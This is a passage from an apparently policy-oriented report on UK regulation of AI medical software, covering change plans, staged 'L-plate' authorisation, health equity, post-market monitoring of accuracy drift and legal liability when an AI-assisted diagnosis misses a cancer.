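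Under the plan, the company could release the retrained version without another submission if it flagged 91% of cancers on images from the new machines and 89% on images from the old ones, but not if it flagged 93% on the new and 85% on the old. In effect, the regulator approves a method and a pass mark before the new model exists.

The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific, and the manufacturer must be able to test them. A plan can cover an update for every customer or one adapted to a single site, which would suit a hospital with new machines. The FDA also recommends telling users in the product's labelling that it has a plan. Manufacturers can already use these plans to retrain or update an algorithm after approval (Medical Device Network, 2025).

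The device must keep its intended use. The Leeds company could plan to retrain its tool on more X-rays, but not to change its use from flagging possible cancer for a radiologist to ruling out cancer. RAPS gives an EU example of a product meant to detect frontotemporal dementia that changes to detect another kind, such as dementia with Lewy bodies. That is a new intended purpose, so the product needs a new assessment even if it detects the second disease well.

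Software built on a large language model (LLM) is harder to fit into a plan. The NHS article raises the question of whether a plan could cover replacing one LLM with another. This could come up often, because a company that rents its LLM from another supplier may lose access to the old version. The company behind the X-ray tool can count how many cancers each version finds, but two LLMs may summarise the same patient's record in different words and make different mistakes. The manufacturer would therefore need a reliable way to grade text before setting a pass mark. Philips had difficulty grading text in the AI Airlock, where radiologists often disagreed with an LLM's grades for completeness.

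A badly written plan could also let a product get worse. Suppose a plan allows the manufacturer to release any version whose cancer detection rate is at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Five updates could then lower the rate from 90% to 85% without breaking the plan. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the assessor originally examined. For the same reason, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of their planned changes.

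The NHS article also connects change plans to monitoring. A fall in a product's performance could trigger an update that the regulator has already authorised. The company behind the X-ray tool, for example, might start retraining it whenever the detection rate at any hospital fell below 85%. Without such a trigger, a change plan makes updating easier but does not oblige anyone to do it.

The MHRA's draft route for planned changes leaves out Class I software, so makers of those products would still judge their own updates, avoiding the delay but with no independent check. A British plan would also do little for CE-marked products, because EU rules would still apply to any update. RAPS explains that changes outside the plan agreed in the EU need a new assessment. A company that sells one version in both markets could therefore release an update only as fast as the slower system allowed.

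The principle has wide support, but the details are unsettled. The MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator agreed in 2023 that plans should be "focused and bounded". When the MHRA presented the idea to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in March 2026, members still had questions about it.

### Staged authorisation and the L-plate comparison

A change plan helps a manufacturer that already has enough evidence for approval. For new AI models, the Commission recommended staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Hospitals would use a new model "under close supervision and tight guardrails" while its maker gathered the evidence needed for fuller authorisation. The MHRA hopes this will give UK patients access to promising models before anyone else in the world.

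The MHRA and HTN both describe the scheme only in outline. The last column of the table lists details that neither of them gives.

| Question | Outline | Details not given |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the product early? | Healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, in partnership with the manufacturer | Who judges readiness; whether GP surgeries and private clinics can take part |
| What limits apply? | Close supervision and additional risk controls | How many patients; which tasks; whether a clinician checks every output |
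| What evidence moves it forward? | Safety and performance in real use | Which measures; how much data; what to compare the product with |
| What happens next? | Full authorisation | The number of stages; time limits; what happens to a product that falls short |

Suppose a company has a more ambitious X-ray tool, intended to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In the first stage, the software might draft reports at three hospitals while radiologists read every image as usual. In the next, radiologists might read only the images that the software found abnormal or uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest. With full authorisation, any hospital could buy the software and use it without radiologists checking that sample. Commissioners advised a similar gradual progression for agentic AI.

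The move from the first stage to the second would be the riskiest. First-stage results would show how often the software and the radiologists disagreed. They would provide much less evidence about what happens when nobody reads most of the normal images, because radiologists would have caught the software's mistakes before they could affect a patient. The random sample would provide some of that evidence, but only if it was large enough to include some of the rare cancers the software missed.

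British rules already allow supervised use of an unapproved device in a clinical investigation, in which patients normally consent to take part. Under staged authorisation, hospitals would probably use the product in routine care while its authorisation was still limited. That could produce evidence from more typical patients, because people who volunteer for research tend to differ from those who do not. But patients could also be helping to test a product without having agreed to do so. An important question for whoever writes the rules is whether hospitals would need to ask patients or only tell them.

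The L-plate comparison is misleading in one respect, because people who pass the driving test can be expected to adapt to unfamiliar roads, whereas the X-ray tool lost accuracy when a single hospital changed its machines. Full authorisation would therefore be safer if the MHRA limited it to conditions like those in which the product had been tested, and if a major update could send a product back to an earlier stage.

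Manufacturers with a CE mark would have little reason to choose staged authorisation, because they can already sell throughout Great Britain. It would appeal mostly to companies that do not yet have enough evidence for a CE mark or that want to start in Britain, so products with the least evidence would probably be over-represented among those using it.

### More use of sandboxes

The Commission also recommended extending regulatory sandboxes, so that regulators, companies and hospitals can develop good practice and test safe ways of introducing products. Unlike staged authorisation, a sandbox such as the AI Airlock gives a company no right to sell its product.

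A sandbox could still help the MHRA design the stages by testing a few products under proposed limits, and checking whether hospitals can collect the evidence, before ministers put those limits into law. The Airlock has done something similar for change plans, which MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists among the main subjects of phase 2. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the third phase, which opened for applications on 6 October, will cover surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their lives.

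The Airlock takes so few products that most companies would benefit only if the MHRA turned its findings into guidance or law. Regulators can also share lessons across borders. At a conference in Boston in October, American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

### Clinical evidence and health equity

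Staged authorisation would let manufacturers produce some of their clinical evidence later, but most respondents in every group the MHRA analysed thought the current requirements for this evidence were insufficient. The Commission can allow this delay and still address their concern only if full authorisation depends in practice on the later evidence. Otherwise, the reform would lower the standard for entering the market without adding a later requirement to compensate.

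Evidence gathered before sale is often narrow. A company can test its software on stored X-rays and count how many cancers it finds. This test does not show whether patients start treatment sooner, because those with flagged X-rays may still wait for a radiologist's review, another scan or an appointment. It also does not show whether the software will work at a hospital with different machines or patients.

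An average result can hide a serious problem for a smaller group. Suppose a company tests its tool on 1,000 patients with cancer, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. If the tool finds 92% of cancers in the majority group and 70% in the minority group, its overall detection rate is still almost 91%. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the tool misses three in ten cancers in the minority group.

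The Commission recommended treating health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. In their foreword, the chairs wrote that they wanted AI to reduce inequalities rather than widen them. If the MHRA applied this recommendation to approval decisions, the company in the example would have to report the 70% result, then improve the tool, limit its use or justify the difference. At present, a company could more easily present equity as desirable but not required.

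Differences like this occur in real products. *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies* (Nguyen, Ren, Jones and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial AI tool on three-dimensional screening mammograms from 4,855 women at one American medical centre. None of the women had breast cancer, and none developed it in the following two years, so every suspicious result was a false alarm. The sample was deliberately diverse, with 27% of the women white, 26% Black, 28% Asian and 19% Hispanic.

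The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. If the tool wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 white women, for example, it would wrongly flag about 21 of every 100 Black women and 11 of every 100 Asian women. Compared with women in their fifties, the odds were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 and 0.6 times as high for women aged 41 to 50. The study included only women without cancer, so it could not measure whether the tool also missed more cancers in some groups. The results show that a hospital's false alarm rate can depend heavily on who its patients are, but they come from one product at one centre and do not show how common such gaps are.

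Requiring results for every group would be difficult, because results from small groups are uncertain. With 50 cancers in the minority group, a measured detection rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 83%. With 500 cancers, the range narrows to about 66% to 74%. A small company may not be able to find 500 such patients before its product goes on sale. This is one of the better arguments for staged authorisation, since supervised use at many hospitals could supply data that no company could collect by itself.

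The same requirement should apply to updates. When the Leeds company retrains its tool for new machines, the tool's average results could improve while its results for one group get worse. A change plan could prevent this by setting a pass mark for each important group as well as one overall.

### The risks of early access

Under staged authorisation, some patients would encounter a product before its maker had shown that it works as well as full authorisation requires. However, the chairs wrote in their foreword that the system must keep out technologies that are "not yet ready". The Commission's main safeguard is supervised use, with extra controls, only by providers that can show they are ready. The Commission also proposed stronger monitoring and enforcement so that the MHRA could act quickly if a product caused harm.

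Supervision protects patients only if the supervisor can notice a mistake in time to correct it. A driving instructor watches one learner and may have a second brake pedal, while a radiologist might be supervising software that has processed hundreds of images that day. The radiologist may also come to trust the software, as the trainees in Glasgow may have done. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the software's result, at least for a sample of patients. That would take staff time, which many hospitals want AI to save.

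The hospitals that qualify may also be unlike the rest. A large teaching hospital with good computer systems and a specialist AI team is more likely to pass a readiness test than a small, understaffed one. Its patients may differ in age, ethnicity, income and severity of illness, and it may have newer machines. A product that works well there could still fail in understaffed hospitals, where staff have less time to notice errors.

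Concentrating early use in a few hospitals would make this hard to detect. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and one in 100 shows lung cancer. Its 200 cancers a year would be enough to estimate a 90% detection rate to within about four percentage points. If 5% of those patients belonged to a minority group, the hospital would see only ten cancers in that group, and the difference between missing one and missing three could easily be due to chance. Ten similar hospitals would together see about 100, which is still few but would give a much more precise estimate.

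Health equity is the Commission's best answer to this problem. If equity is part of safety, good results from a few well-equipped hospitals do not prove a product safe for everyone. The MHRA could therefore require results from several kinds of hospital before full authorisation, including some with older equipment and fewer specialists. The Commission's plan to help providers assess their readiness could widen the choice of hosts, though hospitals would still need money for the staff or equipment they lack.

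Patients elsewhere would avoid the early failures but would wait longer for products that turned out to work. The carers consulted by National Voices feared a two-tier service, and staged authorisation could create one temporarily even if every product were safe. A time limit on each stage would shorten the wait. It would also stop a manufacturer from selling a product indefinitely under provisional authorisation while delaying the study that might show the product did not work.

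## Monitoring AI in use and enforcing the rules

Staged authorisation and planned updates only work if someone notices when a product performs badly. The law gives that job mainly to the manufacturer. Ministers tightened the manufacturer's duties in 2025, but the new rules still depend heavily on incident reports. A tool can lose a lot of accuracy without causing an incident that a doctor would think to report.

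### What manufacturers must do after a sale

The current rules on post-market surveillance came into force in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland stayed under EU rules (Taylor Wessing, *Updated post market surveillance rules for medical devices in the UK*). The British rules add a new part to the 2002 Regulations, according to the MHRA's guidance on *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025). They apply to devices that go on the market or into service from that date, including CE-marked devices, so they cover the many products that no British body assessed before sale.

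Every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that sets out how it will collect and analyse information about its device in use. The plan must provide for feedback from patients and the public, according to NSF's *New amendment increases PMS requirements for medical devices in Great Britain* (2025). The manufacturer must also write up its findings at intervals that depend on the device's class. For software, the minimum is as follows:

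| Class | Report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| I | Post-market surveillance report | Every three years |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to someone's death or to a serious deterioration in their health, even indirectly. The manufacturer must tell the MHRA within 15 days of learning of it, half the time the old guidance allowed. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers file these reports through an online system called MORE, which the MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* (2025) describes. They must then investigate, send a final report and notify the MHRA of any corrective action, such as a recall or a software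 fix.

The rules also require trend reporting for less serious incidents and known side effects. The manufacturer must tell the MHRA about a statistically significant rise in their number or severity if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

These duties are less than 18 months old, and a Class I tool launched in June 2025 may not need its first surveillance report until 2028. The rules had been in force for less than eight months when the Commission's call for evidence closed in February 2026. Most respondents in every group called surveillance insufficient, but they had seen little of the new rules' effects, and some may have been judging the old rules.

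### When nothing looks like an incident

The Leeds company's X-ray tool flagged 90 of every 100 lung cancers at one hospital. After the hospital changed its machines, the tool flagged 82. A radiologist who finds a tumour that the tool missed cannot tell whether the new machines are to blame, because the tool always missed some cancers. The radiologist has also caught the mistake, as the hospital intended. The patient may have waited an extra week or two for the X-ray to be read, but it would be hard to show that the wait did any harm.

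ABHI argued in its evidence to the Commission that device enforcement suits "tangible failures", such as a part that breaks. It said software that supplies information causes harm indirectly, through misleading output, bias, drift or users who trust it too much, and that detecting this harm requires monitoring performance rather than looking for a "smoking gun".

Trend reporting should help because it covers how often incidents happen, but a manufacturer can only find trends in incidents it hears about, and it also needs to know how many patients with cancer the tool examined. Twenty missed cancers in a year would be alarming if the tool had examined 50 such patients, but much better than expected if it had examined 500.

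The surveillance plan could fill this gap by requiring the manufacturer to measure accuracy directly. Participants at the AI Airlock's February workshop thought a change plan should cover only changes whose effects can be monitored adequately, but MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* notes that no one has defined the minimum monitoring required. Participants also warned that a decline may appear only once a product is used with patients or in working practices that differ from the test conditions.

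### One hospital compared with ten

Even a hospital that records every miss may not be able to tell that a tool has deteriorated. For example, a tool's miss rate might double from 10% to 20% when each hospital using it sees only ten patients with the disease in a given period.

| | One hospital, 10 cases | Ten hospitals, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misses expected at the old rate | 1 | 10 |
| Misses expected at the new rate | 2 | 20 |
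| Chance of at least that many (2 or 20) at the old rate | About 26% | About 0.2% |

A hospital that counts two misses has learned very little, because a tool working as well as ever would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. The hospital could also be falsely reassured, because at the new, worse rate it would still have a 38% chance of seeing one miss or none. If the ten hospitals combine their figures and count 20 misses, a tool working as well as ever would be very unlikely to produce that many.

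Pooling can also hide a problem. If the miss rate doubled at only one of the ten hospitals, the expected total would rise from ten misses to 11. A total of 11 or more would occur about 42% of the time even if nothing had changed. Whoever analyses the figures therefore needs to know which version of the software each hospital runs and on what equipment. They could then compare, for example, all the hospitals that have the new X-ray machines with all those that still have the old ones.

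The behaviour of a product already in use can change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied a widely used model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the weeks after the pandemic reached the hospitals, they had 35% fewer patients than in the weeks before, but the model produced 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

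The researchers counted alerts but not how many predictions were correct, so their figures do not show whether, or how far, the model's accuracy fell. The patients who remained in hospital were probably sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Still, nurses and doctors suddenly had far more warnings to deal with, which could lead them to ignore some. Detecting the increase did not require confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital or manufacturer could watch for a similar jump in any tool that raises alerts.

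Newton's Tree is the company behind the FAMOS dashboard in the AI Airlock pilot. Its chief executive said in the MHRA's press release on the Commission's report that the company has seen performance change once systems are in routine NHS use. The company sells monitoring, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the changes it had recorded among X-ray readers in Glasgow.

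### Why few people use the Yellow Card scheme for AI

*Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, on the NHS's advice website, encourages anyone with a concern about a device, including AI, to report it to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, even without proof that the device failed.

Health professionals who responded to the call for evidence said workload contributes to the under-reporting of safety incidents. The MHRA's summary quotes one who wanted a central system that "mirrors" Yellow Card for reporting errors, hallucinations and misdiagnoses. Much of that system already exists for AI products that count as medical devices, though some respondents did not know this.

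Publicity would help with awareness but would not be enough. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the scheme was not designed with AI devices in mind. A doctor can keep a broken infusion pump for inspection, but may not know which version of an AI tool produced an odd summary and may be unable to reproduce it. Staff may also be unsure which mistakes to report, since every diagnostic tool makes some, and respondents asked for guidance on this.

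Under-reporting can cancel out the benefit of combining ten hospitals' reports. In the illustration above, if staff reported only one miss in ten, the ten hospitals together would send in about one report at the old miss rate and two at the new one. Even at the old rate, two or more reports would arrive by chance about 26% of the time, the same as for a single hospital that recorded every miss.

Several respondents wanted a new national system for AI incidents, which could reveal patterns across hospitals. But NHS staff in England already record safety events in a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, and another form could add to the workload that stops them reporting. It would be better to let staff report once and have the organisations share the report. A GP would then not have to work out whether an ambient voice tool is legally a medical device before deciding where to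 report its mistakes.

### What the Commission recommended

The Commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, but several of its other proposals would make the system less dependent on voluntary reports. The most useful is probably more regular performance reporting. A performance report can cover every case the tool handled, or a proper sample of them, so it avoids the problem of missing reports. It could also come much sooner than the surveillance reports the law now requires, whose three-year timescale is long for software that its maker may update every few months.

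The Commission also wanted a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, according to HTN. A company could then warn the MHRA about a fall in accuracy without first deciding whether it amounted to a serious incident. Someone would have to choose how large a fall should trigger a report. In the ten-hospital example, a trigger of 20 misses would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would detect the doubled miss rate only about 54% of the time. A trigger of 16 would detect it about 87% of the time, but would cause a false alarm in 4% of periods. If the MHRA oversaw 500 similar tools and checked them every quarter, the lower trigger would produce about 20 false alarms each quarter, and the higher one about one.

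This is a practical reason for the Commission's emphasis on proportionate surveillance. The recommendation that Robinson quotes would match surveillance to a device's "risks, benefits and related uncertainty". Uncertainty matters because a moderately risky product that thousands of patients have used may need less surveillance than a similar one with little evidence behind it. A tool leaving the first stage of staged authorisation would usually have little evidence.

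The Commission's recommendation to identify devices in use, including their versions, would make it possible to group hospitals sensibly. The grouping also depends on its recommendation to share information, because each hospital holds its own results and competing manufacturers have little reason to publish theirs. Hospitals could also learn from good results, for example by copying how staff use a tool at a hospital where it performs unusually well.

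Several groups that these rules would affect support the general direction. techUK's members said that surveillance should allow for drift and for changes in the setting where a product is used, and that monitoring should be proportionate to risk. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the college's president singled out the support for monitoring and said that getting it right would give doctors confidence to use AI tools.

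The details are harder to settle, such as which measures each kind of product should report. Missed cancers are fairly easy to define for an X-ray tool, but for a tool that summarises records, someone must first decide which omissions count as errors. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* advises manufacturers to specify monitoring from the outset, when they can still build the necessary logs into the product. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA intends to use the results of the Airlock's third phase to inform its guidance and policy on monitoring.

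### The MHRA's powers and the proposed fines

The MHRA already has considerable powers over manufacturers, most of them set out in the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. The table compares these powers with the Commission's proposal. The last column is an assessment of how useful each would be against a gradual loss of accuracy.

| Power | What it allows | Use against gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
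| Information notice | Demand information from a company | Good, once the MHRA has a reason to ask |
| Compliance notice | Order a company to put right a breach by a deadline | Good if the company has neglected its surveillance duties |
| Suspension notice | Stop supply for a limited period to protect health or safety | Severe; can deprive patients of a tool that still helps |
| Safety notice | Impose restrictions, warnings or other steps to protect health or safety | Suits a known danger |
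| Prosecution | Ask a court to impose a fine or a prison sentence | Slow; requires proof of a criminal offence |
| Financial penalties (proposed) | Fine manufacturers that fail to meet legal requirements | Could suit late, missing or inadequate reports |

The MHRA lacks a penalty between sending a notice and prosecuting a company or stopping its sales. If a company repeatedly files poor surveillance reports, the MHRA can send it a notice, but a company that complies just before each deadline loses nothing by waiting. Prosecution would take a lot of effort for an offence that may not have hurt anyone, and stopping sales could harm patients more than the poor reports did. A power to impose moderate fines would give the MHRA a penalty it could use in these cases.

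The 2021 Act already provides for fining companies without going to court. The regulator could impose these civil penalties if it were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that a company had committed an offence. The Commission still recommended fines, which suggests that the scheme is not yet part of enforcement in practice. Ministers may be able to build on the existing law.

HTN says the proposed penalties would apply to manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements, so their effect depends on what the law requires. If manufacturers had no clear duty to measure accuracy, the MHRA could not easily fine one for failing to notice that its tool had become less accurate. The reporting duties therefore need to take effect before the penalties or at the same time.

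Fines could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A manufacturer that expected a penalty whenever its product's accuracy fell would have a reason to measure it less closely. The MHRA could avoid this by penalising companies that fail to monitor or that hide what they find, and by being more lenient with those that promptly report a decline. Ministers would also have to decide how large the fines should be. An amount that a multinational would hardly notice could bankrupt a start-up, and if a fine were smaller than the cost of proper monitoring, companies could save money by paying it instead of monitoring.

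Fines would not help when a product's maker has gone out of business. The NHS website warns that technologies that developers no longer support have a higher risk of reduced performance and need careful monitoring. The hospital may be the only organisation left to monitor them.

### Whether hospitals can do the monitoring

Much of this monitoring could fail because many hospitals have nobody with the time or skills to put the necessary data together. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which patients really had the disease, and hospitals often hold that information in separate computer systems. An industry respondent to the call for evidence said that surveillance depends on trained clinical safety officers and governance teams who can interpret warning signs.

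Some ways of finding the cancers a tool misses take much more work than others. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, with 20,000 chest X-rays and 200 lung cancers a year, uses a tool that flags 2,000 X-rays and misses 20 of the cancers. A radiologist rereading a random sample of the 18,000 unflagged X-rays would have to read about 900 to find one missed cancer. Checking whether the tool flagged the X-rays of the 200 patients with confirmed cancer would be far easier. However, some diagnoses come months later, and this method doesn't count cancers that are never diagnosed.

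A hospital can also track simpler figures, such as the share of X-rays the tool flags each week. If a figure changed suddenly, staff would know to do the more laborious check, although the change alone would not prove that the tool had got worse. FAMOS similarly tracks how often readers agree with an AI tool. For a Class IIa product used in thousands of cases, weekly figures plus a yearly review of confirmed diagnoses might be enough.

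Access to data is partly a problem of trust, because some respondents feared that monitoring would give companies confidential records. In many cases the manufacturer does not need the records, because the hospital could do the matching itself and send only totals, such as 20 misses among 200 cancers, broken down by software version and type of machine. The manufacturer would need images to find out why the tool was failing or to retrain it, and the hospital could decide on that request separately. Totals for small groups still need care, because a table showing one patient with a rare disease at a named hospital might identify that person.

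The Commission's recommendations address the shortage of staff and skills less fully. With its readiness toolbox and shared store of good practice, each hospital might not have to develop its own way of monitoring AI. The contracts it recommended could require the supplier to provide a monitoring dashboard or pay for an annual audit.

None of this gives a hospital the analysts or the links between computer systems that it lacks. A provider that honestly judged itself unready could decline to buy a new tool, but many already use AI. Asking manufacturers to pay would shift some of the cost, though they would probably recover it through their prices. Manufacturers would also then be judging their own products, unless someone else could check the figures.

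National or regional teams could do part of the monitoring for hospitals that cannot do it themselves. They would see enough cases to detect changes that a single hospital would miss, and one analyst could serve many sites. Each hospital would still have to record its software versions and connect its data, which would be hardest for those with the oldest computer systems. If those hospitals stayed outside the scheme, the pooled figures would come mostly from better-equipped hospitals and could look reassuring while an AI tool was failing elsewhere.

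## Who is responsible when AI contributes to harm

If nobody notices that an AI tool has become less accurate, some patients will be diagnosed too late, and they or their families may seek compensation. Device law offers them little help, because it mainly sets duties for the manufacturer. The hospital chooses the tool, sets it up and decides how much time staff have to check its output, and a clinician decides whether to rely on it. Those decisions are covered by other laws, most of which are much older than medical AI.

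In the Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents across all groups said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

### A missed cancer under present law

Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors with claims and complaints, describes a hypothetical case in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). A GP sends a 64-year-old man for a chest X-ray after he has had a dry cough for three months. An AI tool highlights nothing, which reassures the consultant radiologist. The radiologist sees a prominent area near the right lung but attributes it to the aorta and reports nothing significant. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later, scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. A second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality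 that should have led to more tests.

Suppose this happened in an NHS hospital in England that employs the radiologist, and that the tool is standalone software like the Leeds company's. The man's family would probably claim for clinical negligence. They would have to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, which nobody would dispute, that the radiologist breached it, and that the breach caused harm.

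Two court cases set the test for a breach. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises that these cases still govern claims involving AI, but that no court has yet clarified how they apply.

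The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to predict how the courts will handle harm from AI. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only unintended harm. The final version, published in July 2026, offers guidance but does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). After a public consultation, the taskforce largely kept its draft position that existing law can deal with most harm from AI (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

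Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. A court would hear expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done when performing the same task in the same situation. Radiologists who did not understand the tool, or did not properly check its output, would struggle to defend a claim. In this case the X-ray showed an abnormality that should have led to more tests, so the family could probably prove a breach. A breach would be much harder to prove if the abnormality had been so faint that many competent radiologists would have missed it.

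The family must also prove that the mistake probably caused the harm. If a diagnosis at the first X-ray would have given the man a 40% chance of survival, he would probably have died anyway. The family could not recover damages for his death, although they might for the extra pain he suffered. If the chance had been 60%, they could recover damages for both.

Causation is harder to prove when a tool has deteriorated. At the hospital that changed its X-ray machines, the Leeds tool went from missing 10 of every 100 cancers to missing 18. Suppose the hospital carelessly failed to notice, and the tool then missed a patient's cancer. If the tool would still have missed the original ten, the chance that the decline caused this miss is 8 in 18, or 44%. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so the patient would need other evidence, such as whether a retrained version of the tool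 finds the cancer on the same X-ray. That test may not be possible with a large language model, which can answer the same question differently each time.

The taskforce saw no reason in principle why a patient harmed by AI could not rely on "material contribution", under which a claimant may succeed by showing that negligence contributed materially to an injury with several causes. This may not help the patient in this example, because the decline either caused the miss or played no part in it.

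### Who pays, and who faces discipline

The family would normally sue the hospital. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. An NHS trust also has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning it remains responsible for their care even if it hands over part of the work. The taskforce says that this duty continues when a trust uses AI to help with diagnosis. Clyde & Co therefore thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

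Compensation would come from the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts. The hospital remains the legal defendant, but NHS Resolution handles the claim and pays the costs. Hospitals with fewer and cheaper claims pay less into the scheme. The scheme covers care involving AI, including pilots with NHS patients. It also covers staff who use a tool their hospital has not approved, if they use it to treat NHS patients as part of their job. It does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

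The radiologist in this case would therefore not have to pay damages personally. GPs in England have a similar state scheme for their NHS work, but doctors in private practice need their own insurance or indemnity. Some policies neither clearly cover nor exclude losses involving AI, which Clyde & Co calls "silent AI" exposure.

Separately from any compensation claim, the General Medical Council could investigate whether the radiologist is fit to practise. The Professional Standards Authority reviews such decisions by ten professional regulators. Because the investigation concerns whether a doctor is safe to work, a habit of approving AI results without looking at the images could matter more than a single missed tumour. NHS Resolution's schemes pay for negligence claims, while doctors join organisations such as Medical Protection partly for help with disciplinary proceedings and inquests.

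### Why it is hard to sue the developer

The patient had no contract with the software's developer. The family could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show that it was careless in designing, testing or monitoring the tool, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce concluded a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. In this case a radiologist read the X-ray, so the developer could argue that the hospital had accepted responsibility for catching mistakes.

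A company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model may also struggle to pass a claim on to the model's developer. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of such models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 would suit the family better because it makes producers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not anyone was careless. But Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* notes a ruling that software is not a "product". Clyde & Co suggests that the Act may not cover a chatbot but might cover radiology equipment with AI built into it.

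The family's rights could therefore depend on how the hospital bought the algorithm. If the Leeds company had sold it to a scanner maker that built it into a machine, the family might have a claim under the Act. Because the hospital installed it as separate software, they probably have no such claim. The missed cancer would be just as serious in either case, and the patient would not know how the algorithm had been supplied.

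A hospital that has compensated a patient can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but only if the developer was also liable for the same harm. If the software is not a product and the patient could not prove that the developer was negligent, the hospital's claim would probably fail too. The hospital would then have to rely on its contract.

### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

A clinician using AI can face an accusation whether they accept its advice or reject it.

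| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | The advice helped | Patient may come to harm; clinician may have trusted the AI too much |
| Clinician rejected it | Patient may come to harm; clinician may have ignored good advice | Clinician prevented a mistake |

Refusing to use AI is not necessarily safer. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours. The radiologist could be negligent if there was no logical reason for leaving it out.

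Negligence law should in theory prevent liability sinks, because it does not blame doctors for mistakes that no reasonable doctor would have caught, but it may be difficult to say what a reasonable check involves. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as they would with any other test. Doctors consider whether a blood test result makes sense for the patient but do not repeat the laboratory's work. A similar check of AI would be a reasonable burden. But if courts expect a radiologist to find everything the software missed, or a GP to remember every sentence an AI summary left out, almost any error could look like a failure to check.

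Patients and their families also have practical reasons to blame the people who provided the care. The clinician made the decision and signed the record, but the family may never find out why the software failed. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation "far more likely" than claims against developers.

Medical Protection's warning that doctors could be held "wholly liable" for wrong AI suggestions overstates the financial risk to NHS employees, whose hospitals would normally be the defendants. The warning fits private doctors better, but Medical Protection has an interest in shifting the cost of their claims to developers. The missed X-ray abnormality is also an imperfect example of a liability sink, because the radiologist could have seen it. NHS doctors can still face investigations and inquests over a tool they did not choose.

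Sometimes nobody may be liable. If a clinician reasonably relied on an AI tool that turned out to be wrong, a negligence claim could fail. The hospital's non-delegable duty might not help, because it is normally a duty to ensure that patients receive reasonable care, not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. If the patient could not sue the developer either, they would receive no compensation. Protecting clinicians from blame without changing the law on developers could therefore leave more patients uncompensated.

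A 2025 white paper from Medical Protection's charitable foundation, the University of York and researchers in Bradford suggested that AI tools should give clinicians information instead of recommendations until the law changes. This might encourage doctors to think for themselves, but it could also weaken regulation, because software that only informs a decision is more likely to belong in Class I or to fall outside the device rules.

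### The shared-responsibility model

Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition of liability sinks and its view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The Commission's answer was the shared-responsibility model. The table shows how the model applies to each party in the missed cancer case. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the Commission.

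| Party | Main responsibility | In the missed-cancer case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Make the product safe, explain its limits and monitor it | Tell the hospital how many cancers the tool misses, and on which machines |
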